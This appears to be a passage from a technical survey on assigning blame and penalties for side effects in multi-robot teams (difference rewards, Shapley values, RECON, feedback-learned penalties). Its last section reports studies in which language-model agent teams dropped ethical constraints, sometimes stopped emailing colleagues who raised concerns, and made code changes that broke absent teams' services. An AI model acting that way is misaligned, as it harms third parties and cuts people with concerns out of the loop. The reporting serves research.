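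The blame a difference reward assigns to each agent depends heavily on the default action. Suppose both robots wait and meet in the corridor one step later. If the default is the detour, each robot's difference is 10. If the default is waiting, each robot's difference is 0, although the corridor is just as blocked. The aristocrat utility avoids choosing a default by subtracting the average over the agent's own policy. If robot 2 goes at once and robot 1 is equally likely to go or wait, robot 1's average penalty is 5, so its difference is 5 if it goes and −5 if it waits. Castellini and colleagues prove that subtracting this average leaves the expected learning update unchanged. Calculating a difference reward requires the complete reward function or a simulator that can replay the same situation with another action. When neither is available, Castellini and colleagues train a network to predict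 the team's reward.

A Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, considers changes by groups of agents as well as by one agent at a time. Let $\Delta(G)$ be the amount by which the robots in a group $G$ could lower the penalty if they all changed and the others did not. Robot $i$'s share is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{G \not\ni i} \frac{|G|!\,(n-|G|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\Delta(G \cup \{i\}) - \Delta(G)\big]$$

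where $n$ is the number of robots. This is the average reduction that robot $i$ adds if the robots change one after another in random order. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists the properties that make these shares attractive. They add up to the total, agents with equal contributions receive equal shares, and an agent that never makes a difference receives nothing.

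The table compares the methods on two cases. The first is the three-robot case above. In the second, three robots with large shelves are in a corridor, and the penalty is 10 whenever the corridor contains at least two large shelves.

| Method | Robots 1 and 2 could each remove the harm, robot 3 could not | Total | No robot could remove the harm alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the robot's best alternative | 10, 10, 0 | 20 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
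| Shapley value | 5, 5, 0 | 10 | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 10 |
| Average participation | 4.3, 4.3, 0 | 8.6 | 1.9, 1.9, 1.9 | 5.7 |
| RECON | 4, 4, 2 | 10 | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 10 |

In the second case, two large shelves remain if any one robot changes what it does, so the difference method assigns no blame. RECON also changes one robot at a time, but its term $R_N^*$ gives every robot a positive score, so the three robots still share the whole penalty. The same term assigns part of the penalty to an uninvolved robot in the first case.

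In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) found both problems with the difference method in a simulation. Four agents each chose between two levels at every step. The team succeeded if at least $m$ of them chose the lower level, but all four always chose the upper one. With $m = 1$, the method assigned more blame in total than the team had lost, and with $m = 2$ it assigned none. The Shapley shares added up to the loss for every value of $m$.

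Shapley values take a lot of computation, however, because they require a calculation for every possible group of robots. With 25 robots there are about 34 million groups, and with 100 there are about $10^{30}$. RECON compares each robot only with its own alternatives, so if every robot could have carried one of two other loads, 100 robots would need 200 comparisons per joint state. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) considers the same computational demands for teams of language-model agents that share credit for a task. It recommends difference rewards by default, and Shapley-style shares when fairness matters most and enough computation is available.

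### Shares that reward the wrong change

An individual penalty has to do more than divide blame fairly, because each robot will choose its actions to reduce it. Suppose the highest possible penalty is 10, robot 2 carries a large shelf, and robot 1 can carry one of three loads:

- a cabinet, which incurs a joint penalty of 6 whatever robot 2 carries;
- a long shelf, which incurs 7, but only in combination with robot 2's large shelf;
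- a small box, which incurs nothing.

| Robot 1 carries | Joint penalty | Robot 1's difference | Robot 1's Shapley value | Robot 1's share under RECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cabinet | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3.7 |
| the long shelf | 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| the small box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the small box is ruled out because it would lose too much task value, the long shelf gives robot 1 a lower Shapley value and a lower share under RECON, even though it does more harm. Robot 2 could also have prevented the harm from the long shelf, so part of the blame shifts to it. Of these measures, only the difference rises with the joint penalty.

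Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can avoid every problem of this kind. They consider four properties:

- the shares add up to the total loss;
- agents that contribute equally receive equal blame;
- an agent that makes no difference receives none;
- an agent's blame does not rise when it changes to a policy that is at least as good for the team.

No method has all four properties. The difference method lacks the first, and the Shapley value lacks the fourth. RECON faces the same trade-off, although the theorem is about whole policies and RECON assigns blame to states. Its shares add up to the penalty and treat equal contributions equally, but it violates the third property in the three-robot case and the fourth in robot 1's choice between the cabinet and the long shelf.

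Another of their experiments shows the weakness of the Shapley value in behaviour that unfolds over time. One agent steered through a grid, and a second could override its moves at a cost. The second agent planned with a model of the first, and the researchers varied the model's accuracy. The team did best when the model was accurate. The difference method and average participation, which the researchers propose, also gave the second agent the least blame in that case, but the Shapley value did not. Average participation calculates how far each possible group could reduce the loss, divides that amount equally among the members that can make a difference, and averages over all groups. The total blame it assigns never exceeds the loss, but it usually leaves some of the loss unassigned, as with the totals of 8.6 and 5.7.

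Rustagi and Saisubramanian compare credit-assignment methods on four criteria: whether they scale to a few hundred agents, permit decentralised planning, allow for different kinds of agents, and restrict counterfactuals to the features that cause side effects. They judge that only RECON meets all four. The last criterion describes RECON's own design, and they note that difference rewards could meet it with some modification. They do not consider whether an agent can lower its own penalty while increasing the joint one.

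### One local state in many joint states

LVI needs a penalty for each of the robot's local states, but RECON calculates blame for joint states. It connects the two by setting

$$R_N^i(\hat{s}_i) = B_i(s)$$

for every joint state $s$ that contains the local state $\hat{s}_i$. The original corridor shows the difficulty. When robot 1 is inside with a large shelf, its blame is 5 if robot 2 is there and 0 if robot 2 is elsewhere. The equation assigns both numbers to the same local state. In the published algorithm, each assignment replaces the previous one, so the final penalty may depend on the order in which a program goes through the joint states.

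A program could store the average instead. If robot 2 is in the corridor in one run out of five, robot 1's average penalty for being there is 1. This is the correct expected value of robot 1's share as long as robot 2 keeps its policy, but robot 1 can no longer tell from it when the harm occurs. Under a task-first order with enough slack, any positive penalty is enough to make robot 1 avoid the corridor, so it would detour in all five runs to prevent harm in one.

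The algorithm also requires a calculation for every joint state, which no computer could carry out for a large team. On a 15 by 15 grid, 25 robots have about $6 \times 10^{58}$ combinations of positions. Rustagi and Saisubramanian describe the penalties as based on the task-only policies, and their program's run time grows only about linearly with the number of robots, so the program probably considers only the joint states that those policies produce.

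### Penalties for policies that have changed

A robot that changes its route can enter states for which RECON has calculated no blame and where its individual penalty is still zero. Rustagi and Saisubramanian acknowledge that side effects may persist for this reason. To address this, they use supervised learning to predict the penalty in other states, with the penalties calculated for the task-only policies as training examples. In one version, they also train on the counterfactual states.

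In the warehouse, the prediction depends on the size of the robot's shelf, how far the shelf has been processed, and whether the robot is in a narrow corridor, but not on the time or the other robots. A robot that has caused harm with a large shelf in one corridor will therefore predict a penalty with a large shelf in any corridor at any time.

In the original corridor, suppose that each robot's state includes the time, that the slack applies to its whole trip, and that the robot breaks ties in favour of its task. Without generalisation, each robot has a penalty of 5 for being in the corridor at the moment when the two robots originally met, and none at any other time.

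| Penalty applies | Slack per robot | Robots that replan | Result | Steps in total | Joint penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the original moment only | 1 or 2 | both | both wait | 10 | 10 |
| at the original moment only | 1 or 2 | one | one waits | 9 | 0 |
| at any time | 1 | one or both | both go at once | 8 | 10 |
| at any time | 2 | one | one takes the detour | 10 | 0 |
| at any time | 2 | both | both take the detour | 12 | 0 |

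Without generalisation, two robots that replan together both wait and meet again. Generalisation makes each robot's predicted penalty the same for waiting as for going, so neither has a reason to wait, even when waiting would have solved the problem. The robots can then reduce harm only by staying out of the corridor, which needs twice the slack. The generalised penalty is too broad, but it is safer than the overly specific one it replaces if the robots have enough slack, because a team that avoids the corridor entirely cannot block it.

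The metareasoner could instead recalculate blame each time the robots change their policies. In an earlier version of their paper, Rustagi and Saisubramanian write that this would work but would take much more computation, with no guarantee that every round would improve the policies. Zheng and colleagues recalculate each agent's share in every round of training, so the shares change with the agents' behaviour.

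### Tests with up to 100 robots

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings:

| Setting | Grid | Task | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed | 20 by 20 | collect chemical samples and deposit them for analysis | several robots with samples are close to coral |
| Kitchen | 15 by 15 | cook and deliver soup, or clean | food or dishes for the soup are near smelly garbage bins |
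| Warehouse | 15 by 15 | take a shelf to the counter and return it | several robots with shelves are in the same narrow corridor |

Each setting had five layouts. A robot received 100 for finishing its task and lost 1 for each step before that. Each move succeeded with probability 0.8; otherwise, the robot slid into a neighbouring cell.

The researchers ranked a team of 25 robots by blame and let the top 10% replan, then larger shares up to the whole team. On the seabed and in the warehouse, the joint penalty stopped falling once half the team had replanned, but in the kitchen it fell steadily. The researchers therefore let half the team replan in their other main tests, which included teams of up to 100 robots. RECON with generalisation produced the lowest penalties in all three settings, and training on counterfactual states helped further in a few cases.

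They report that letting the whole team replan reduced penalties further, by more than 60%. This is hard to reconcile with the levelling-off at one half in two of the settings, unless most of the further reduction came from the kitchen, larger teams or generalisation. They consider replanning for every robot impractical in large systems.

Run time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots between 10 and 100. RECON took longer than the difference reward because it had to compare more counterfactual states, and generalisation added a little more time. All of this computation happens before the robots start moving, so it does not delay them. C-LQL, by contrast, requires coordination at every step, and Choudhury and colleagues tested it with at most seven robots. RECON appears to scale better, but its tests did not include C-LQL, so they do not show which method removes more harm in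 a team that both can handle.

The comparison with difference rewards is also weak because the modified difference reward in these tests subtracts the highest penalty among a robot's counterfactual states, whereas RECON subtracts the lowest. Suppose the joint penalty is 10 with a robot's large shelf, 6 with a small one and 0 with none. RECON's difference is 10, and the baseline's is only 4. Rustagi and Saisubramanian describe subtracting the highest penalty as an aggressive way to assign blame, but it gives the smallest difference. In the kitchen and the warehouse, this baseline did no better than the task-only policies. An ordinary difference reward, which compares a robot's behaviour with its absence, might have done better.

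The settings also make the penalty easier to split than the original corridor does. Because the logarithmic formula penalises even a single robot with a large shelf, leaving the corridor always reduces the harm, whatever the other robots do. The robots' local states contain no clock, so a fixed policy cannot make a robot wait exactly one step and then go. It can send the robot around the corridor, and if two robots both go around, they do not block the corridor.

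The penalty in the test with physical robots could also have been split into individual ones. Two small wheeled TurtleBots carried boxes of different sizes across an indoor area, and the share of states with side effects fell from 40.33% under the task-only policies to 10.33%. According to Rustagi and Saisubramanian's project page, the penalty applied when either or both robots crossed marked locations. One robot could therefore incur it alone, and an individual penalty for those locations would have been enough to teach each robot to avoid them.

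### Harm that remains after everyone replans

Some side effects remained in the simulations even when every robot replanned, partly because the task takes priority over avoiding them. If a robot's only route within the slack leads through a corridor, more slack would help, but a better way to divide blame would not.

The results of Rustagi and Saisubramanian also suggest a second cause, which is that the robots' individual penalties were wrong or missing for the new routes. RECON left less harm with generalisation than without it, although the tasks and their priority were the same, so at least some of the harm that remained without generalisation was avoidable. A third cause is chance, since a robot that plans to pass beside a corridor will sometimes slide into it.

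### Whether replanning half the team prevents identical responses

Rustagi and Saisubramanian let half the team replan because the penalty had levelled off at that point and because changing fewer robots is more practical. They do not argue that this prevents robots from all making the same change. The original corridor might suggest that it does, since the harm there disappears if only one robot replans.

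Ranking the robots by blame tends to select both members of a pair. Suppose 12 robots block six corridors in pairs, and some pairs do more harm than others. The two robots in a pair have equal blame, so they rank next to each other, and the top six robots are the three worst pairs. If the selected robots respond by waiting one step, both members of each pair wait and all six corridors remain blocked. If they respond with a detour, three corridors become clear, but each takes two detours when one would have been enough.

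Choosing one robot from each pair would clear all six corridors with the same number of changes. Even six robots chosen at random would include at least one from 4.6 of the six pairs on average, and would clear those corridors if they took detours, although they might miss the worst ones. To choose one robot from each pair deliberately, the metareasoner must record which robots cause harm together. It already has this information when it calculates the joint penalty, but ranking robots by individual blame discards it.

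## Where the penalty comes from and how far it can be trusted

To choose one robot from each blocking pair, the metareasoner needs a penalty function that covers combinations of robots. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume it has one. In practice, designers rarely foresee such harm, so someone would have to learn the penalty after deployment, and any mistakes in it would affect the robots' plans.

In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian and colleagues introduced a way for a single agent to learn the penalty, and they analysed it further in 2022. The agent collects examples of actions and their penalties, then trains a model to predict the penalties of other actions. It then replans, giving its task priority over the predicted penalty.

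### Five kinds of feedback

Saisubramanian and colleagues compare five sources of examples. When people do not give an exact penalty, the agent records a fixed penalty $k$ for every action it treats as harmful. In the experiments, $k$ is the highest penalty in the problem.

| Source | Procedure | What the agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | the agent picks a state and an action at random and asks how bad the action would be | the exact penalty |
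| Approval | the agent picks at random in the same way, but the person only approves or disapproves | 0 if approved, $k$ if disapproved |
| Corrections | a person watches the agent follow its task-only policy, stops it before a harmful action and names a better one | 0 for the better action, $k$ for every other action in that state |
| Demonstrations | a person performs the whole task a few times | $k$ wherever the agent's task-only policy would have acted differently, otherwise 0 |
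| Exploration | the agent mixes its task-only policy with random actions, preferably in a simulator if mistakes are risky | the penalty it incurs |

Random queries give an unbiased sample, but few people could put an exact number on an isolated action, such as pushing a box left from a particular cell. Approval is easier to give but contains less information. A strict person disapproves of every harmful action, so the agent can't tell mild harm from severe harm. The agent never learns about mild harm from a lenient person, who disapproves only of severe harm.

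Corrections and demonstrations have a different bias, because the agent treats alternatives to the person's choice as harmful. If a robot plans to pass a rug on the right and the person demonstrates passing on the left, the robot records a penalty for passing on the right, even though either side would do. Exploration doesn't require a person to watch, but someone must still program the penalties if it takes place in a simulator.

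### How well one agent learns

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested these sources on simulated 15 by 15 grids. In one problem, a robot incurred a penalty of 5 or 10 for pushing a box over certain surfaces. In the other, a car incurred a penalty of 5 for driving fast through a puddle, or 10 if a pedestrian was nearby. Driving slowly avoided the splash but doubled the cost of a move.

Corrections required few examples, but a person had to watch the agent constantly. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced side effects with 500 examples. Lenient approval did worse because mild harm remained. More demonstrations did not reliably help, because they contained few examples of harm and none from places the person had not visited. The demonstrated actions could also reduce task value by more than the slack allowed. Agents that learned from demonstrations still did better than agents that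 learned nothing.

When every path to the goal crossed a harmful surface, strict approval became less useful because the agent had to choose the milder harm but could not tell which harm was milder. Demonstrations did about as well as the other sources in this setting.

The results were similar whether the agent explored by acting at random 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. The agent stayed mostly near its usual route, but Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that the states near that route are often the ones that matter for the task.

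The penalties in these tests were simple. The box-pushing model predicted them from six combinations of two features: whether the robot was pushing a box and which of three surfaces it was on. The driving model had eight combinations. The tests show that an agent can learn a handful of numbers from a few hundred answers, which is much easier than learning how harm depends on a whole team.

The agent can also learn the penalty only if its state includes the features that determine the harm. In another test, the researchers removed the surface type from the model, and the agent performed worse. Suppose a third of the pushes in its examples cross a rug, with a penalty of 10, and the rest cross bare floor, with no penalty. A model whose only input is whether the robot is pushing will predict a penalty of 3.3 for every push, however many such examples it learns from. The route with the lowest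 predicted penalty is then the one with the fewest pushes, even if it crosses the rug.

A weighted sum may also be more sensitive than a ranking to errors in the penalty. The researchers compared their task-first agent with one that maximised a weighted reward adapted from relative reachability. The weighted agent did poorly with a penalty learned from random queries, however many queries it had, but did much better with a perfect penalty model and sometimes matched the best possible result. However, the researchers had changed the original method substantially and reported only one weight, so the test does not show that weighted rewards in general are more sensitive to errors.

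If an agent cannot learn the penalty, people can change its surroundings instead, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call environment shaping. The agent shows a person some typical routes. The person estimates the harm and chooses the change, such as moving a table or removing a rug, whose reduction in the penalty most exceeds its cost. The agent needs no model of the penalty, but the person still has to estimate the penalty in the same units as the cost of the change.

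### Asking about a whole team

Choudhury and colleagues extend approval to joint actions. A simulator shows people either randomly chosen combinations of states and actions or trajectories in which the robots mostly follow their task-only policies, and people approve or disapprove of what they see. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates the penalty for combinations that nobody has judged.

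With five box-pushing robots, random queries worked better as more were asked, and the results came close to those with a perfect penalty model. Results from trajectories fluctuated. With five painting robots, random queries did better than trajectories at first, but both methods halved the side effects with enough queries.

Choudhury and colleagues attribute the fluctuation to the narrow range of situations in the trajectories. A single agent could manage with examples from near its usual route, but robots that coordinate to avoid a penalty may switch to combinations of actions that nobody has judged. The model then has to predict whether those combinations are harmful.

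Random queries would work less well for the corridor. Of the 160,000 combinations of positions for two robots on a 20 by 20 grid, only one puts both in the single corridor cell. Even 7,000 random queries, the largest number in the single-agent tests, would have only about a 4% chance of including it. A trajectory of the two task-only policies would show the blocked corridor immediately, but probably not that it is also blocked if both robots wait one step, so a designer would need both random queries and queries from trajectories.

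A person's approval or disapproval of a joint action also does not show which agents were responsible for a side effect. C-LQL needs a separate penalty for each group, but if a person disapproves while five robots are pushing boxes, the response does not identify the pair that made the noise. A single disapproval does not distinguish a penalty of 5 from one of 10 either.

Choudhury and colleagues assume that people's answers contain no errors and that the learned model generalises them correctly. When harm is rare, even a low error rate matters. Suppose people judge 1,000 joint actions, of which 10 are harmful, and are wrong 5% of the time. They will disapprove of 9 or 10 harmful actions and about 50 harmless ones, so roughly five out of six disapprovals will be wrong. The robots would then use much of their slack to avoid harmless actions. The slack limits that waste, but it doesn't reveal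 the harm that people missed.

### Harm that depends on history

Both team models also assume that harm is immediate. Suppose instead that people tolerate three blocked corridors a day but abandon their work at the fourth, for a penalty of 10. No fixed penalty $c$ per blockage can represent this, because it would have to satisfy both $3c = 0$ and $4c = 10$.

*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for such cases. A finite-state controller is a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of nodes and moves between them according to what just happened. Five nodes would be enough for the corridor: one each for zero, one, two and three blockages, and one for four or more.

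The method learns the controller from trajectories that people have labelled by severity of harm. The controller's nodes are hidden, so the learning algorithm alternates between estimating which nodes the controller passed through and adjusting the controller to fit the labels. Designers must still provide the features that the controller monitors, such as speed, puddles and pedestrians. In tests, a controller with four nodes classified about 67% of new trajectories correctly. In box pushing, accuracy was 91% with eight nodes after training on 75 trajectories. In driving, it was 89% with seven nodes after training on 300.

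The planner then adds the current node to the agent's state and solves

$$\max_{\pi} V_1^{\pi}(s_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_1^*(s_0) - V_1^{\pi}(s_0) \le \delta, \qquad F_c^{\pi}(s_0) \le d_c \ \text{ for every category } c$$

where $F_c^{\pi}(s_0)$ is the expected discounted frequency of harm in category $c$, and $d_c$ is its cap. This combines a limit on task loss over the whole run with a cap on side effects.

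Srivastava and colleagues compared the method with lexicographic planning that had a perfect model of immediate penalties. In the history-dependent driving problem, a car caused mild harm if it drove fast through puddles for more than a quarter of its route, and severe harm if pedestrians were nearby. In box pushing, the harm depended on how much of the rug the robot dirtied. The table gives the share of simulated runs with any side effects when the slack was 25% and every cap was 0.

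| Problem | Task-only policy | Lexicographic planning | Controller method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing, immediate harm | 97% | 97% | 0% |
| Driving, immediate harm | 100% | 100% | 0.05% |
| Box pushing, history-dependent harm | 97% | 98% | 0% |
| Driving, history-dependent harm | 100% | 99% | 0% |

In box pushing, the controller method found no policy at all with a slack of 15%, because none could satisfy both limits.

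Lexicographic planning failed even when harm was immediate, so history cannot be the only reason it failed. Srivastava and colleagues also blame the local slack. In a small test, the robot had a total slack of 5 and could protect the rug by wrapping the box, at a loss of 5. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, the local rule allowed a loss of only 0.05 per action, so the robot could not wrap the box. A fairer test would compare the controller with an immediate penalty under the same limit on the whole run.

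The box-pushing test is also weak evidence that the agent can keep track of history. Dirtying even 1% of the rug counted as mild harm, and the cap on mild harm was 0, so the robot only had to keep the rug clean. Driving is a better test because the car could pass through some puddles without causing harm.

These failures also make it more likely that the solver in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* applied the slack less strictly than the formula requires. That solver greatly reduced harm with the same slack formula, though on different maps and with different measures of harm.

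Srivastava and colleagues tested only single agents. In a team, the controller's node would depend on what all the robots had done, as a record of floor wear would. A robot could use the node to choose its actions only if it knew enough about the others' behaviour. Robots using C-LQL observe the other members of their groups, so they might be able to keep a shared count. Robots that replan separately with RECON would need some way to receive the count.

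### Teams of language models

Two studies from 2026 examine harm caused by teams of language models. Neither uses a MASE-MDP or computes policies that rank the task above a penalty, so they can test some of the assumptions behind the MASE-MDP but not the methods for solving it.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks. In ten, a simulated consultancy wrote business proposals in situations where real companies had faced action from US regulators, such as increasing a regional bank's profits. The other two were software tasks: recommending news articles in a dataset where misinformation attracted more views, and deciding which patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

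A language model graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, using criteria adapted from the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. For the software tasks, the researchers measured either views and the share of misinformation recommended, or costs and the share of sepsis cases missed. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1.

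| Task | Business, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused some consultancy tasks and received high ethics scores for it, but refusals explained only about 22% of the ethics gap on those tasks. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared on two of the three kinds of task. The researchers found no general gap for the two GPT models they tested.

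Their transcripts suggest that teams did worse because managers divided the work into narrow parts, and agents tended to drop ethical constraints that nobody had written into their part. In the consultancy, agents also sometimes stopped emailing those who raised concerns. These findings support the multi-agent models' premise that testing each agent alone is not enough, although here the agents shared one goal instead of having separate tasks.

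The researchers calculated the ethics scores afterwards and never gave them to the agents to minimise, so the study does not test a separate penalty. They also designed the tasks so that business goals conflicted with ethics. A team that pursued the business goal more effectively could therefore score lower on ethics without any special failure of coordination.

A designer could use such a grader to supply a penalty, but the penalty would be noisy. On 74 proposals, the grader's ranking had a correlation of 0.57 with people's, where 1 would mean identical rankings. People confirmed the overall gap, giving teams an average ethics score of 0.38 and single agents 0.72.

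*The Helpful Agent Problem* tests a penalty. Two agents have separate programming tasks but share a code repository, and one sometimes needs a change to a file that the other owns. In a trap task, the obvious change breaks a service that belongs to an absent team, while a more careful change meets the same need without breaking anything. For example, the obvious change might raise a size limit for every service, while the careful one adds a separate limit for the service that needs it.

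The researchers tested one model, GPT-6-Luna, on 200 trap tasks in each of four conditions. The default had no penalty and no feedback on harm. The second penalised harmful favours. The other two reported downstream errors after each task. One gave raw feedback, which listed the files that agents had just edited, and the other gave causal feedback, which identified the code that caused the failure. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

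| Condition | Favours granted | Harmful share of favours | Harmful favours | Harmless favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 155 (77.5%) | 43.9% | 68 | 87 |
| Harm penalty | 141 (70.5%) | 24.1% | 34 | 107 |
| Raw feedback | 165 (82.5%) | 25.5% | 42 | 123 |
| Causal feedback | 174 (87.0%) | 20.7% | 36 | 138 |

With the penalty, the number of harmful favours fell by half. The agents granted 141 favours, of which about 62 would have been harmful if they had chosen harmful changes as often as before. So of the 34 harmful favours avoided, about 28 were due to safer changes and only 6 to granting fewer favours. Causal feedback led to almost as few harmful favours as the penalty, and to 31 more harmless ones.

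The comparison does not isolate the effect of a penalty, because agents in the penalty condition also received repeated feedback about harm. Some or all of the improvement could have come from that feedback. Unlike a planner, a language model that reads about a scoring penalty has no algorithm that makes it minimise the penalty.

The agents' incentives also differ from those in a MASE-MDP. An agent can easily avoid the penalty by refusing a favour, because refusing hurts only the other agent's task. In a MASE-MDP, the task reward covers the whole team, so a refusal that made the other agent fail would use up slack. Every trap task had a harmless solution, so an ideal planner could have completed all the tasks without harm, even with no slack. The 34 remaining harmful favours therefore came from the agents' failure to find or choose the harmless change, and ranking the objectives differently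 would not necessarily fix that.

The penalty was also unusually reliable because the researchers had written tests for the absent teams' services. An ordinary repository might not have such tests for every team a change could affect.

How much a penalty could help also depends on the model. In the main experiments, which had no penalty, the share of favours on trap tasks that were harmful ranged from 25% to 75% for three of the models. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 it was at most 1.4%, so a penalty could hardly have lowered it.
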